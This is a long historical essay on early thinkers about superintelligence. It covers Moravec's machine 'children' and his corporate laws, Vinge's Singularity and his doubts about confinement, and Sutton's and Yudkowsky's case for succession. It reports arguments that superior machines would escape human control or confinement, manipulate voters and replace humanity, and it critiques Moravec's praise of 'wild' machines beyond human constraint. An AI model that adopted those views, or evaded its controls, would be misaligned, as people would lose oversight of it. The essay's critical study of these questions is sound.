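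Platt suggested to Moravec that the machines might bring about humanity's demise. In a passage that Elon University reproduces, Moravec replied that he did not consider it a demise. He said the robots would be a continuation of humanity and would not mean its extinction, just as a new generation of children does not mean the extinction of the adults before them.

Good and Moravec therefore disagree less about what will happen than about who has to benefit for it to count as a success. Good wanted a machine that would serve people, so he required that it stay under their control. Moravec saw the culture as the long-term beneficiary and the machines as its new members. He distinguished "tame" superintelligences, which people could induce to look after them for a while, from "wild" ones beyond human constraints, and wrote in the same synopsis that the future belongs to the wild ones. By his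 standard, a machine that escapes from human control has grown up, although Good would count this as a failure.

In this respect his optimism is unconditional, but his definition of the children includes what looks very like a condition, that they share human values. In the best-known sentence of *Robot* (1999), quoted in a description of the book on Pablo Stafforini's website, Moravec writes that the machines will "share our goals and values". In 1991 he had likewise described them as learning human skills, sharing human goals and "being shaped by our values". He stated as fact that the machines would develop this way and did not make anyone responsible for ensuring that they did.

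### Pensions, laws and exile

Moravec did set conditions for the people alive during the transition. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) described at length the kind of arrangements he later argued for in *Robot*. He began with an economic problem. Once robots run farming and manufacturing, people can earn a living only by selling services to one another, but they must still buy food and goods from the robot industries. Robots don't buy services such as haircuts, so money flows into the industries and hardly any comes back. In the extreme case, warehouses fill with essential goods that nobody can afford.

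His remedy was to tax the robot companies and pay the proceeds to everyone as a pension. Governments would expand social security by gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. Moravec told the artist Dike Blair that "we will retire the entire human race" (Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*). Only people would ever have the vote, so the main political task of the century would be to protect the pension.

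Moravec imagined that the companies would obey because they would be designed to. Powerful reasoning modules would plan a company's actions, but much simpler modules would decide which outcomes it found desirable. People would write into these simpler modules something like the whole of corporate law, with human rights and antitrust rules, and weights to settle conflicts between the rules. Such a company would have "no desire to cheat". "Police" clauses would make law-abiding companies act together against any that broke the law, and the antitrust rules would split companies that grew too large.

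Moravec saw no serious moral problem in keeping very superior minds without rights, because a robot, unlike a human slave, "can be constructed to enjoy the role". This answers Wiener's doubt about intelligent slaves better than Good's reply did, because Moravec proposed to design the machine's wishes from the start.

Anyone or anything that wanted to become much more powerful would have to leave Earth. People could improve their health, strength and intelligence within broad human limits, but somebody who wanted to become a robot would give up legal standing as a human, along with the pension, the vote, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get a severance payment large enough to set up a homestead in space. Moravec used the name "Exes" for both these emigrants and space divisions whose parent companies had failed.

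In the Wired interview, Moravec said that crafting the machines and the laws controlling them would be "the most important thing humanity ever does" (Elon University). His answer to the question of who would see to this was better than Good's, because he named voters, lawmakers and the best minds of the century. The laws would delay a replacement that he welcomed, but they would also protect the retired humans. Moravec cared about these people as well as the benefit to their culture, and he wanted the replacement to happen without cruelty to them.

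### Whether the arrangements would hold

Moravec admitted that the built-in laws would need adjusting. Companies with no desire to cheat might still find "creative interpretations", so the laws would need "a period of tuning" until they did what people intended. Wiener's bottle factory example raises the same problem. Tuning works if people can survive and correct each mistake, but these companies would be more intelligent than the people doing the tuning.

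Competition between tribes could also undermine the pension. Moravec expected people to live in small tribes that levy their own taxes, and noted that companies would leave any tribe that taxed too heavily. He thought this would teach the tribes modesty. It might also drive taxes down everywhere, since each tribe does better with a small tax on a company than with no company. He told Blair that the scheme needed "a little bit of human collusion", with international rules requiring companies to pay tax to the local population. Such a minimum tax would solve the problem if every tribe kept to it, but each tribe would gain by undercutting the others.

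The voters are a weaker safeguard than they look. In the same article Moravec predicted that companies competing for customers would build ever more accurate models of human psychology and use subtle cues to steer people, "like adults redirecting toddlers". He also predicted that tax would be a company's biggest expense. The companies would therefore be steering the same people who set their taxes and write their laws. Unless the built-in laws forbid companies to influence politics, and define influence so well that a superintelligence can't get around the definition, the retired humans may vote for whatever the companies prefer. Good made a similar point in 1970 about a machine that recommends its own operators.

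Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, argued that any rules strict enough to be effective would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind. Moravec's answer for Earth was that every company would carry the same laws, and the law-abiding majority would act together against an outlaw. The largest difficulty is that his own predictions undermine this answer in space. He expected the Exes' built-in laws to lose their importance as the Exes redesigned themselves, and the frontier, "less restricted and more competitive", to develop faster than Earth.

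Even a modest difference in growth would let the Exes overtake Earth. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Exes start with an economy one hundredth the size of Earth's and grow by 10% a year while Earth grows by 5%. They catch up after about 99 years, and about 50 years after that their economy is ten times as large as Earth's. Moravec thought that the police clauses might need to extend to "planetary defense", but a police force that grows more slowly than the outlaws cannot protect anyone indefinitely. Earth's companies would also have divisions in space, but these would only narrow the gap in growth, because they would still be paying for the pensions.

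Moravec wrote that an Ex that falls behind its neighbours "is likely to be eaten", and its matter, energy and useful thoughts put to work for somebody else's goals. He added that this might routinely happen to humans who stayed too long on slow Earth before leaving. His best reason for hoping for something better was reputation. Exes would live for a very long time and remember billions of individuals, so a cheat would find few partners and decent Exes would do better. He also doubted that a former human would choose to become a psychopath.

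Reputation gives powerful agents a reason to deal fairly with one another, because they may want to trade again. It protects Moravec's retired humans much less, because they have very little to sell. They would be safe if the Exes judged each other by how they treated the weak, as people sometimes do, but Moravec gave no reason to expect this, and he said that Darwinian selection would remain "the final arbiter". The conditions might therefore secure a good retirement for some generations, but they cannot make it last. He seems to have accepted that, since he promised only that tame superintelligences could support people "for a while" and spoke of a comfortable retirement "before we fade away".

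### Joining the machines

Moravec proposed that people who did not want to fade away could become machines themselves. His procedure, later called uploading, is best known from *Mind Children*, and he described it again in *The Universal Robot*.

A robot surgeon opens the skull of an awake patient and places a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the brain to scan the top few millimetres. The surgeon uses the scan to write a program that imitates this layer of tissue, then refines it until its signals almost match those of the real cells. When the patient is satisfied, the program takes over the layer's work and the surgeon removes the tissue. The hand then moves down a fraction of a millimetre and the process repeats until the skull is empty. The patient never loses consciousness or even a train of thought. Finally, the surgeon disconnects the old body, which dies, and connects the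 program to a new one.

The gradual method is meant to show that the person survives. If no single step ends somebody's existence, it's hard to say how the whole series could. But the surgeon checks only whether the signals match, and a sceptic would dispute that matching signals are enough to preserve the person. Moravec made the question harder in 1993 by suggesting that an emigrant might leave a copy behind on Earth, "psychologically modified to prefer staying". If there can be two such copies, an unbroken train of thought doesn't settle which is the original.

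A future in which people choose to become machines by uploading is much easier to welcome than one in which machines push them aside, but uploaded people would still face competition. Moravec's patient soon turns a dial to think 10,000 times faster, so a friend's five-second sentence seems to take about 14 hours. He therefore alters his mind to get bored more slowly, then adds memory, and these are "but the first of many changes". In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that any mind that hopes to be immortal must be ready to adapt constantly from the inside. Someone who keeps up with the Exes for long enough may end up with as little in common with the original patient as the Exes have.

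Moravec thought that even people who neither left nor uploaded might survive as simulations. In an extract from his book in progress that Blair printed, he predicted that an expanding bubble of "cyberspace", matter reorganised into pure computing, would absorb whatever it met and recreate it internally. The absorbed beings might carry on without noticing. He told Platt that robots were much more likely than biological children to resurrect their ancestors. Being simulated would be survival of a sort, if a simulation of a person is that person. It also requires the machines to find people interesting enough to simulate and to treat them well afterwards, so their goals matter here too.

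### Whether descent is a reason to welcome them

Parents hope their children will live well and expect them to care about some of the same things, and don't normally welcome them merely because of their ancestry. It is hard to see why a parent should be glad of a machine that learned everything in human libraries and used it only to cover the galaxy with copies of itself. The machine would have inherited human culture in the sense of having its information. It could prove the theorems and build the bridges, but it would keep the poetry, if at all, as data about an extinct species.

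Moravec's point that culture holds more information than DNA does not support his view of machines as humanity's children, because the quantity of information is a poor measure of what matters. A warehouse of invoices may contain more information than the genes that make people capable of affection. Moravec also overlooked how genes keep human values within a certain range. However strange one generation's beliefs seem to the last, both have brains that grow in much the same way, with similar capacities for love, pain and boredom. Machines that can rewrite themselves have no such constraint, and Moravec's uploaded patient begins to adjust his own boredom within hours of the operation.

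Moravec's best answer is that the machines will resemble people in the ways that count, because they will grow up among humans, doing human jobs and pleasing human customers. He expected Exes to keep a rarely altered "constitution" alongside their frequently changed designs, because even a superintelligence cannot foresee the effects of changing its deepest principles. Former companies would probably retain much of corporate law, and former humans would remain "humanly decent". This reasonably explains why values might change slowly. But Moravec also expected constitutions to evolve by Darwinian selection, with the more effective ones spreading. Over the very long periods for which he wanted culture to survive, human values would last only where they helped an Ex to compete.

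Another doubt about Moravec's comparison is whether the machines would be conscious. Good valued a world of unconscious machines at zero, and the children in the comparison are people whose lives can go well or badly. Moravec expected conscious machines and told Blair why. He argued that a robot that works among people needs models of their feelings to predict them. It also needs states that function like emotions, such as a fear that makes it slow down near danger. If it applies the same models to its own behaviour, it will describe itself as afraid or loving, and he thought this mixture "very close to human consciousness".

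That explains why a robot would say that it was afraid, but not whether it would feel anything. The philosopher John Searle raises a similar question with his "Chinese Room" thought experiment, in which a man follows written rules so well that he conducts an intelligent conversation in a language he doesn't understand. When the philosopher Colin McGinn used this against *Robot* in the New York Times, Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*, replied that the man would need perhaps 50,000 years of rote work for each second of conversation. This is a fair reply to anyone who relies on picturing the man in the room, since nobody can picture a process of that size, but it doesn't establish that the process understands or feels. Someone who found Moravec 70% convincing on this would still be accepting a 30% chance of irreversibly handing the universe to machines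 with no experiences.

The comparison with children gives people very little reason to welcome machine successors unless those successors are conscious, live well and keep enough of what people value. The programmer Bill Joy, who attacked Moravec's vision in 2000, worried more that people would not survive if it came true.

### Succession today

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, defends a similar view. In a lecture in Singapore in June 2025, he called AI "the inevitable next step in the development of the universe" and thought the outcome would be an "unalloyed good", according to *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), a report by NUS, the university that hosted him. He also warned that many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control. Daniel Faggella, who interviewed Sutton for his podcast The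 Trajectory, runs a series on how to create a "worthy successor" to humanity (Faggella, in *Richard Sutton*). The word "worthy" implies that some successors would not be.

Sutton gave his argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 (Patel, in *Richard Sutton*). He said that no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, so nobody can decide how the world should be run. He expected researchers to eventually work out how intelligence functions and to continue past the human level. Over time, he argued, the most intelligent things would gain resources and power. Succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, therefore seemed inevitable to him, and he encouraged people to think positively about it.

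This resembles Moravec's argument from competition, except that it does not involve asteroids. Sutton was more careful about the value of the result than his lecture suggests, since he told Patel that the outcome could be bad as well as good. Moravec considered the machines humanity's children because of how culture passes to them, whereas Sutton said that it is "our choice" whether to regard them as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to be horrified. If that is right, kinship cannot be the reason for welcoming them. People would need another reason to choose one way, most obviously what the machines are like.

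Patel accepted all four steps but objected at this point. The Nazis were human, he said, and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about giving them power. Calling the machines part of humanity therefore doesn't settle whether to be comfortable with them. Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence over what happens, that humanity's record is poor, and that people shouldn't feel entitled to the future just because they were here first. These are reasons for modesty, but they don't distinguish a good change from a bad one. Patel replied that a Russian unhappy with the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of revolution was being offered.

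Patel then drew a different lesson from the comparison with children. Good parents don't plan their children's careers, he said, but they do try to give them sound values before they gain any power, and people could do the same for AI. Sutton asked whether there are universal values on which everyone can agree. Patel thought not, but said this doesn't stop anyone from giving children a good education. Patel had the stronger argument, because parents can be relaxed about their children's independence largely because they have spent years raising them. Taking Moravec's comparison seriously means expecting the same effort from whoever builds the machines.

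Sutton agreed that general principles were worth teaching, though he expected the children to develop values that seem strange to their parents. He added that people should seek change that is voluntary "rather than imposed on people". This condition is substantial and humane, but the first step of his own argument implies that nobody can guarantee it.

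## Vernor Vinge and a future that cannot be controlled

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. He agreed with Moravec that competition would bring superhuman machines whether or not anyone wanted them, but he was much less sure that people should welcome them. He also gave their arrival the name still used for it, the Singularity.

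### From a novelist's problem to a forecast

Vinge later said he first used the term "Singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls his short January 1983 column in Omni magazine his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction prints the column's main passage under *Singularity*. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then pass far beyond human understanding. He compared the change to the centre of a black hole, which nobody can see into. He thought the singularity already troubled science fiction writers, because a story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress and keep the world intelligible.

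Ten years later he turned this into an argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He defined the Singularity as the point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and said that creating minds with greater than human intelligence would cause it. Von Neumann had spoken of an "essential singularity" in the 1950s, but Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress that had become too fast to follow. Without superhuman minds, Vinge expected only a glut of inventions that society would never properly absorb.

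Vinge's definition combines a claim about speed with a claim about ignorance. He supported the first by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a solution by letting animals live or die, but people can imagine what would happen, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds that could imagine outcomes at much higher speeds would leave people as far behind as people have left the animals. The claim about ignorance rests on the thought that new ideas would then no longer come from us.

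Some results of a superintelligence's actions could be predictable even if the actions themselves were not. A beginner who cannot foresee any of a chess master's moves can still predict who will win. Similarly, somebody who knew a superintelligence's goals could predict much about the outcome without knowing how the machine would bring it about. In 1995 Vinge told Wired that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the Singularity (quoted by Elon University). If that were so, nobody would have grounds for either optimism or pessimism, yet Vinge himself devoted several pages to what life after the Singularity might be like. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated on the Extropians' mailing list whether posthumans would really be beyond understanding.

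### Four routes to superhuman intelligence

Vinge listed four ways in which the Singularity might come about:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman mind.
- The links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

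Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence. If each had a 30% chance of success and they were independent, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. But he said that the first three all depend on better hardware. If those three succeed or fail together, the figure falls to 51%. The number of routes therefore justifies less confidence than it seems to, and his case depends mostly on the hardware trend.

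Researchers disagreed about when hardware would match the brain. In August 1992 the computer company Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks, and most participants accepted Moravec's estimate of ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could leave existing machines ten billion times too weak. At Moravec's rate of improvement, a thousandfold every 20 years, closing that gap would take about 67 years, until roughly 2059.

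Vinge thought that in this last case the Singularity might never come. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. The result would look like a golden age, with very powerful machines but no further progress. He also warned that developing the software would probably involve many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

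### "If it can happen, it will"

Vinge was therefore confident only if the technology was possible, and he mentioned that Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued it was not. But if the Singularity can happen, he wrote, it will. Even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it, work would continue, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, and those who forbid it merely ensure that somebody else gets it first.

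Vinge's argument is a good one against a ban by one country, but it is weaker against an agreement among all the countries able to build the machines, which is the case he described. Governments in deadly fear of the same thing have a strong common interest in stopping it. Their ability to keep an agreement would depend largely on whether they could catch cheats, which Vinge did not discuss.

The argument also fits badly with his view of the machines. People race because they expect the winner to gain an advantage, but Vinge held that a superhuman machine would not be anybody's tool. Such a machine would give its builder no advantage over a rival, so competitors who believed him would want to stop at the most advanced machine they could still control.

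Unfortunately, they might not know which machine that was. Vinge expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers involved, who would protest that they had been "just tweaking some parameters". Companies and governments that each take the next profitable step could thus lose control without any of them deciding to. This argument supports his conclusion better than the one he made. But he could turn out to be wrong if people could measure how close they were to losing control, because the competitors would then have a selfish reason to stop in time.

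### Fast minds and different minds

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind that runs much faster. At a million times human speed, it would live through almost two years in a minute and about 19,000 years in a week. Vinge guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. He didn't explain why, but later in the paper he wrote that a mind whose capacity never grew would start to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years.

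Strong superhumanity is a better kind of mind, not merely a faster one. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would produce any human insight, even after a thousand years of a dog's life. The result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. He found it hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like, but thought it a better guide to life after the Singularity than speed alone.

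He complained that most speculation about superintelligence assumes the weak kind. Some of the earlier optimists' examples do, such as Good's fast components and Moravec's uploaded patient. The weak kind may still be enough to start an intelligence explosion. At a million times human speed, researchers who needed only to think could do a century's work in under an hour. Research that depends on experiments would go much more slowly, because chemical reactions and factories would not speed up with the researchers' thinking. Fast minds that studied their own design might also soon find out how to become strongly superhuman.

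### Why no condition satisfied him

Vinge quoted Good's docility condition in full and credited him with capturing the essence of the runaway, but said that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's "tool", any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

The complaint is fair to the 1965 paper, the only work by Good that Vinge's bibliography identifies, but less fair to Good himself, who had considered such consequences elsewhere. The comparison with animals is also weaker than it sounds, because rabbits did not design people and had no say in what people would want. The example shows that a more intelligent creature doesn't automatically serve a less intelligent one, but it doesn't show that building one that would is impossible. Human adults do a great deal for babies, who are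 far less intelligent, because parents evolved to care for them. Vinge would need a reason to think that engineers could not give a machine a similar disposition.

Vinge's other opponent was Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler agreed that superhuman intelligences would soon be available and that they threatened the existing order. By Vinge's account, he thought people could surround them with rules or physical barriers, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge called this Good's machine "with a dose of caution". Drexler's proposal improves on Good's in one respect, because people would check what the machine produced and would not have to rely on its instructions for controlling it.

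Vinge replied that confinement is impractical because a mind that far outpaces its keepers would eventually find a way around it. He also argued that machines held back by strict rules would lose out to less restricted rivals, an objection that applies to Moravec's corporate laws as well.

Whether competition works that way depends on who bears the damage. Drivers don't buy cars without brakes to save weight, because they would be in the crash. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing the rules earns a company an extra £20 million a year but creates a 1% yearly chance of an accident that costs the world £100 billion. The expected damage is £1 billion a year, 50 times the gain. But if the company would suffer only a thousandth of the damage, it expects to lose £1 million and gain £20 million, so it removes the rules. Making the company legally liable for all the damage would reverse the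 decision, provided that it could pay and that courts survived the accident to enforce the law. Vinge's argument is therefore strongest for the worst accidents, after which nobody could collect compensation.

Vinge also seems to have been thinking of rules that stop a machine from doing what it otherwise would. Such rules block useful actions along with harmful ones. A machine that shared its makers' goals might lose little usefulness by comparison, and Vinge came close to describing one. He called the idea of building rules into the machine, as in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, a "wonderful" dream, and imagined a willing slave a thousand times as capable as its owner, which could grant every safe wish and have 99.9% of its time left over. He didn't say why engineers could not make the slave willing. Vinge left the passage out of a slightly changed version of the paper.

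### The outcomes he feared, and a rule for superiors

Vinge wrote that the era after the Singularity could be "pretty bad" and that the human race might become extinct. He also repeated Drexler's dark joke that, with nanotechnology, governments might decide they no longer needed citizens.

Vinge thought that extinction might not be the most frightening outcome. A superhuman civilisation would still have uses for minds of human ability, as components of devices or of larger minds. Some might only process signals. Others might be very like people, but with a single-minded dedication that would have put them in a mental hospital in 1993. They might be the closest thing left to human beings. Vinge did not say whether they would suffer or have any life apart from their work, and whether this outcome is worse than extinction depends on that.

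Vinge used people's treatment of animals as his model for how superiors treat inferiors, and this led him to what he called Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He clearly remembered hearing of the rule in the 1960s but could not find where Good had stated it, so he asked for help in his bibliography. He had found only related work on how humans should behave towards extraterrestrials. The attribution depends on Vinge's memory, but it is plausible because Good worried in 1965 about whether machines could feel pain and whether people should dismantle obsolete ones.

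Vinge found Good's rule wonderful and paradoxical. He said most of his friends did not believe it, because it is hard to say what anybody gains by following it. The ordinary Golden Rule can benefit the person who follows it, since a neighbour who receives help may return the favour. Under Good's rule, the inferiors who benefit have little to offer in return, and the superiors who could reward the kindness may never hear of it.

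An intelligence explosion might give a machine a motive, absent in ordinary life, to follow the rule of treating inferiors kindly. A machine that designs a better one will soon be the inferior itself, so it would want its successor to follow the rule. But being kind to people would not by itself make the successor kind. The machine would do better to design the successor to be kind to its predecessors, and it could do that while treating people however it liked.

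Vinge used the rule more modestly. He suggested that if people managed to follow it, that might indicate something about how plausible such kindness is in this universe. The reasoning is that one case in which the powerful are kind without getting anything in return is some evidence that others will be. By the same reasoning, people who hope for mercy from machines but don't extend it to animals have a reason to expect less of it.

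### Making people cleverer instead

Vinge thought nobody could prevent the Singularity, but he believed that people could influence how it began. He wrote that "we are the initiators" and that small things trigger even the largest avalanche, though it may not be clear which small action would help. The approach he explored was intelligence amplification (IA), which uses computers, networks and biology to increase people's abilities.

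Vinge expected intelligence amplification (IA) to be much easier than building a mind, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in the human brain. He thought IA was already happening, mostly unrecognised, since every improvement in finding and sharing information was in some sense a gain in intelligence. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

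Most of Vinge's proposals were for ordinary computer science departments. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, artists to work with programs as partners, and local networks to make committees cleverer than their members. He wanted decision-support programs to be less like oracles and to take guidance from their users as well as inform them. In Good's plan, by contrast, people would ask the machine for instructions. Vinge expected the Internet to make the fastest progress. For the more distant future, he considered direct links to the brain. He thought a connection carrying only 100 bits a second would help stroke victims, while one through the optic nerve might carry a million but would require electrodes to be placed very precisely.

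Amplifying human intelligence is attractive because an amplified person already has human aims, so nobody has to work out how to supply good ones. People would also take part in the Singularity instead of just watching it. In Vinge's most hopeful version, humans become "their own successors", and their knowledge of where they came from tempers any injustice.

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification (IA) would be clearly safer, but admitted that he could not show it. An informal reviewer had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create a "rather sinister elite". Vinge thought that evolution had taught people to treat competition as deadly, so a mind that grew out of a human one might be more dangerous than one built from scratch. Even a network that woke up along with all of humanity might be a nightmare. He also noted that his tools for committees would, in politics, enforce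 the power of whoever made the rules. He concluded only that people should consider IA and that it might give them more options.

Vinge's doubts are sound, but they don't show that the two paths are equally risky. People know a great deal about human cruelty and have long experience restraining the powerful, but they would have no experience with a mind built from scratch. Such a mind might be kinder than any human, as Vinge said, or it might have no concern for people. Vinge's own argument from competition is a bigger problem for IA. Once a program is much better at a task than its human partner, the partner's corrections mostly make things worse, and a rival can gain by leaving the human out.

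### Was Vinge an optimist?

Vinge was a qualified optimist, although people often describe him as an unconditional one. He was certain that superhuman intelligence would arrive if it was possible, but not that people would benefit from it. When he mentioned his own "rampant technological optimism", it was only to add that he would feel more comfortable if its arrival were a thousand years away instead of twenty.

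Vinge presented the good outcome in the paper by asking what people would want if they could have their most extravagant hopes. They would become immortal, or at least live as long as they could make the universe last. Those who chose to remain unaltered would be treated benignly, and perhaps given the appearance of being masters. Vinge described this treatment as a goal but did not say who should achieve it. By the usual tests, he was a fatalist about the singularity who hoped for the best, rather than a conditional or unconditional optimist.

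Vinge argued that a mind must grow to live forever without repeating itself like a tape loop, and he asked what fellow feeling the enlarged mind could have for the person it had once been. Strongly superhuman minds would also exchange thoughts through connections far richer than speech, and might copy and merge parts of themselves. He concluded that the new era was too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil, because that frame assumes separate, unchanging minds that can tell each other very little.

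Merging minds would upset some moral ideas but leave much of morality intact. It would be hard to say who had kept a promise or deserved a punishment if that person had since become part of three others. But pain is bad whether the mind that feels it is large or small. If the Singularity killed everybody who had not joined it, the victims would be separate minds, the kind the old frame fits, and so are the people who now have to decide whether to build the machines. Vinge partly conceded this, since he expected some notions of ethics to apply in the new era and saw a glimmer of them in the Meta-Golden Rule.

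Vinge consoled his readers by saying that much of what people value ("knowledge, memory, thought") need never be lost. The list resembles Moravec's cultural inheritance. Both leave out love, enjoyment, and the people who do the knowing and remembering.

### The forecast in October 2026

Vinge dated his forecast carefully because the journalist Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent three decades promising success within thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His abstract was bolder, predicting that the technological means to create it would exist within thirty years, by 2023. He later allowed for other possibilities. *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), his outline for a lecture, contrasts "soft" (slow) takeoffs with "hard" (sudden) ones, and in 2007 he gave a talk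 on what would follow if the Singularity did not happen.

Superintelligence did not arrive before 2005, Vinge's early limit, and a little over four years remain before his late one, 2030. On 28 September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, published a warning with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* defines an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. It cites Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely finished research tasks that would take its staff days. The paper adds that some experts think full automation could come within the next few years.

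These are companies' reports about their own work, and finishing a quarter of the tasks may amount to less than a quarter of the progress, since the remaining tasks may be the hardest. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that the researchers treat an explosion as uncertain, and that limited hardware, work that resists automation and diminishing returns to research could all slow or prevent it. Even so, this is much stronger evidence than Vinge had in 1993, when he extended a hardware trend and guessed that machines would one day take over research. By 2026 they were doing a substantial part of it.

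In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that leading developers thought the Singularity was beginning, but defined it as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Vinge's definition required minds more intelligent than people. An AI that speeds up research may still fall short of good researchers in important ways, so the developers could be right by their definition even if Vinge's event is still in the future. If full automation came in 2028 and compressed years of progress into months, the Singularity could easily arrive by 2030, as he forecast. If one of the obstacles slowed the process by a few years, it would arrive after 2030, which would have surprised him.

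Vinge imagined a runaway that might happen "in the blink of an eye". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth towards a vertical asymptote, where progress would become infinite at a fixed date, is harder to get than recent economic models suggest. It requires the generation time, meaning the time to go once around the feedback loop, to shrink rapidly towards zero. If building and testing each new system always took at least a month, there could be at most 12 generations a year. Capability that doubled with each generation would still grow about 4,000-fold in a year, but it would never become infinite. This result does not contradict Vinge's forecast, because his Singularity is a point where old models fail and does not require infinite growth.

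The September paper disagrees with Vinge most about what governments can do. It calls for companies to report how much of their research they have automated, for auditors to work inside the companies, and for governments to be able to limit the pace of progress. Vinge thought such efforts would fail even if every government was terrified. The paper partly supports his reasoning, since it also warns, as InfoCom reports, that a small lead could grow into a decisive advantage for one company or state. But it treats the race as something governments could still restrain before an intelligence explosion begins.

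## The Extropians and Yudkowsky's early case for speed, 1996 to 2000

Vinge thought nobody could stop the Singularity and was not sure anyone should look forward to it, but Yudkowsky, one of his readers, decided to bring it about as soon as possible. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled borrowing one of Vinge's books from a library and reading on page 47 that minds greater than our own would take the world beyond human understanding. His first thought was that Vinge was right, and his second was that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he published *Staring into the Singularity*. From 1996, when he was 17, until 2000, he argued that people should build a superintelligence quickly and let it decide what to do next.

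### Optimism as a principle

Yudkowsky found his audience among the Extropians. Max More, the philosopher who led the Extropy Institute, set out their beliefs in *The Extropian Principles* (1998). He defined extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement, and Extropians as people who try to increase it. He called the philosophy a brand of transhumanism, which holds that people should use technology to go beyond their present biological limits. More later explained in *Principles of Extropy* (2003) that extropy was a metaphor, not a real force.

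Optimism was one of the principles. More recommended it as a practical attitude, since people who expect to solve a problem are more likely to try, and he contrasted it with both blind faith and resignation. This is good advice for someone deciding whether to start work, but it isn't evidence that the work will turn out well. It also suits problems where people can recover from a failed attempt. More was less excited about Vinge's forecast than many of his readers. He expected a surge of progress, slowed by institutions and the need to cooperate with other people, and he doubted that anything would change the world overnight.

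Histories usually credit the Extropian Mark Plus with coining the word "singularitarian" in 1991. At first it meant someone who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity in human history. Yudkowsky (2000) quoted that definition in *The Singularitarian Principles*, noted that it was not his, and redefined a singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence and works to that end.

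### Hanson's objection to a sudden runaway

In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised a discussion of Vinge's idea of the singularity, partly on the Extropians' mailing list. He complained that many people foresaw huge, fast change but few agreed on what it would be or why they expected it. He hoped to focus the argument by keeping to the views of Vinge, the person most associated with the word "singularity".

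Hanson's main objection was economic. Vinge expected progress to accelerate as the minds producing it became faster. In his exchange with Finney and colleagues, Hanson pointed out that progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become enormously faster in the last century without much effect on the rate of progress.

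Hanson thought that a faster or cleverer mind makes some kinds of work cheaper, which produces a jump in output but not lasting acceleration. If an economy grows by 3% a year and such minds suddenly double its output, it may well go on growing by 3% afterwards. A runaway requires each improvement to raise the rate of further improvement. He doubted this would happen, because people make the easiest improvements first and the rest are harder.

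Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, replied that computers might have done too little of the world's thinking so far to matter. Once they had thousands or millions of times the brainpower of humanity, he thought, they might solve problems that much faster. Hanson found this a plausible way to think about growth, but he estimated that it implied a doubling time of perhaps two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge.

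Still, an economy that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in a decade. Hanson had a good argument against a transformation within weeks, but growth at the rate he proposed would leave people very little time to correct a mistake.

Vinge's reply disappointed Hanson. Vinge now claimed only that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of continued technical progress, and that progress after it would be harder to understand than earlier progress. He ranked a very sudden takeoff as the most likely outcome. The second most likely was no Singularity at all, because people might never learn to manage the complexity of large software. Hanson concluded that Vinge's concept of the Singularity did not include his dramatic opinions about timing, and that Vinge was unwilling to defend those opinions.

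Hanson called a passage in Yudkowsky's *Staring into the Singularity* the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth.

### Doubling every two subjective years

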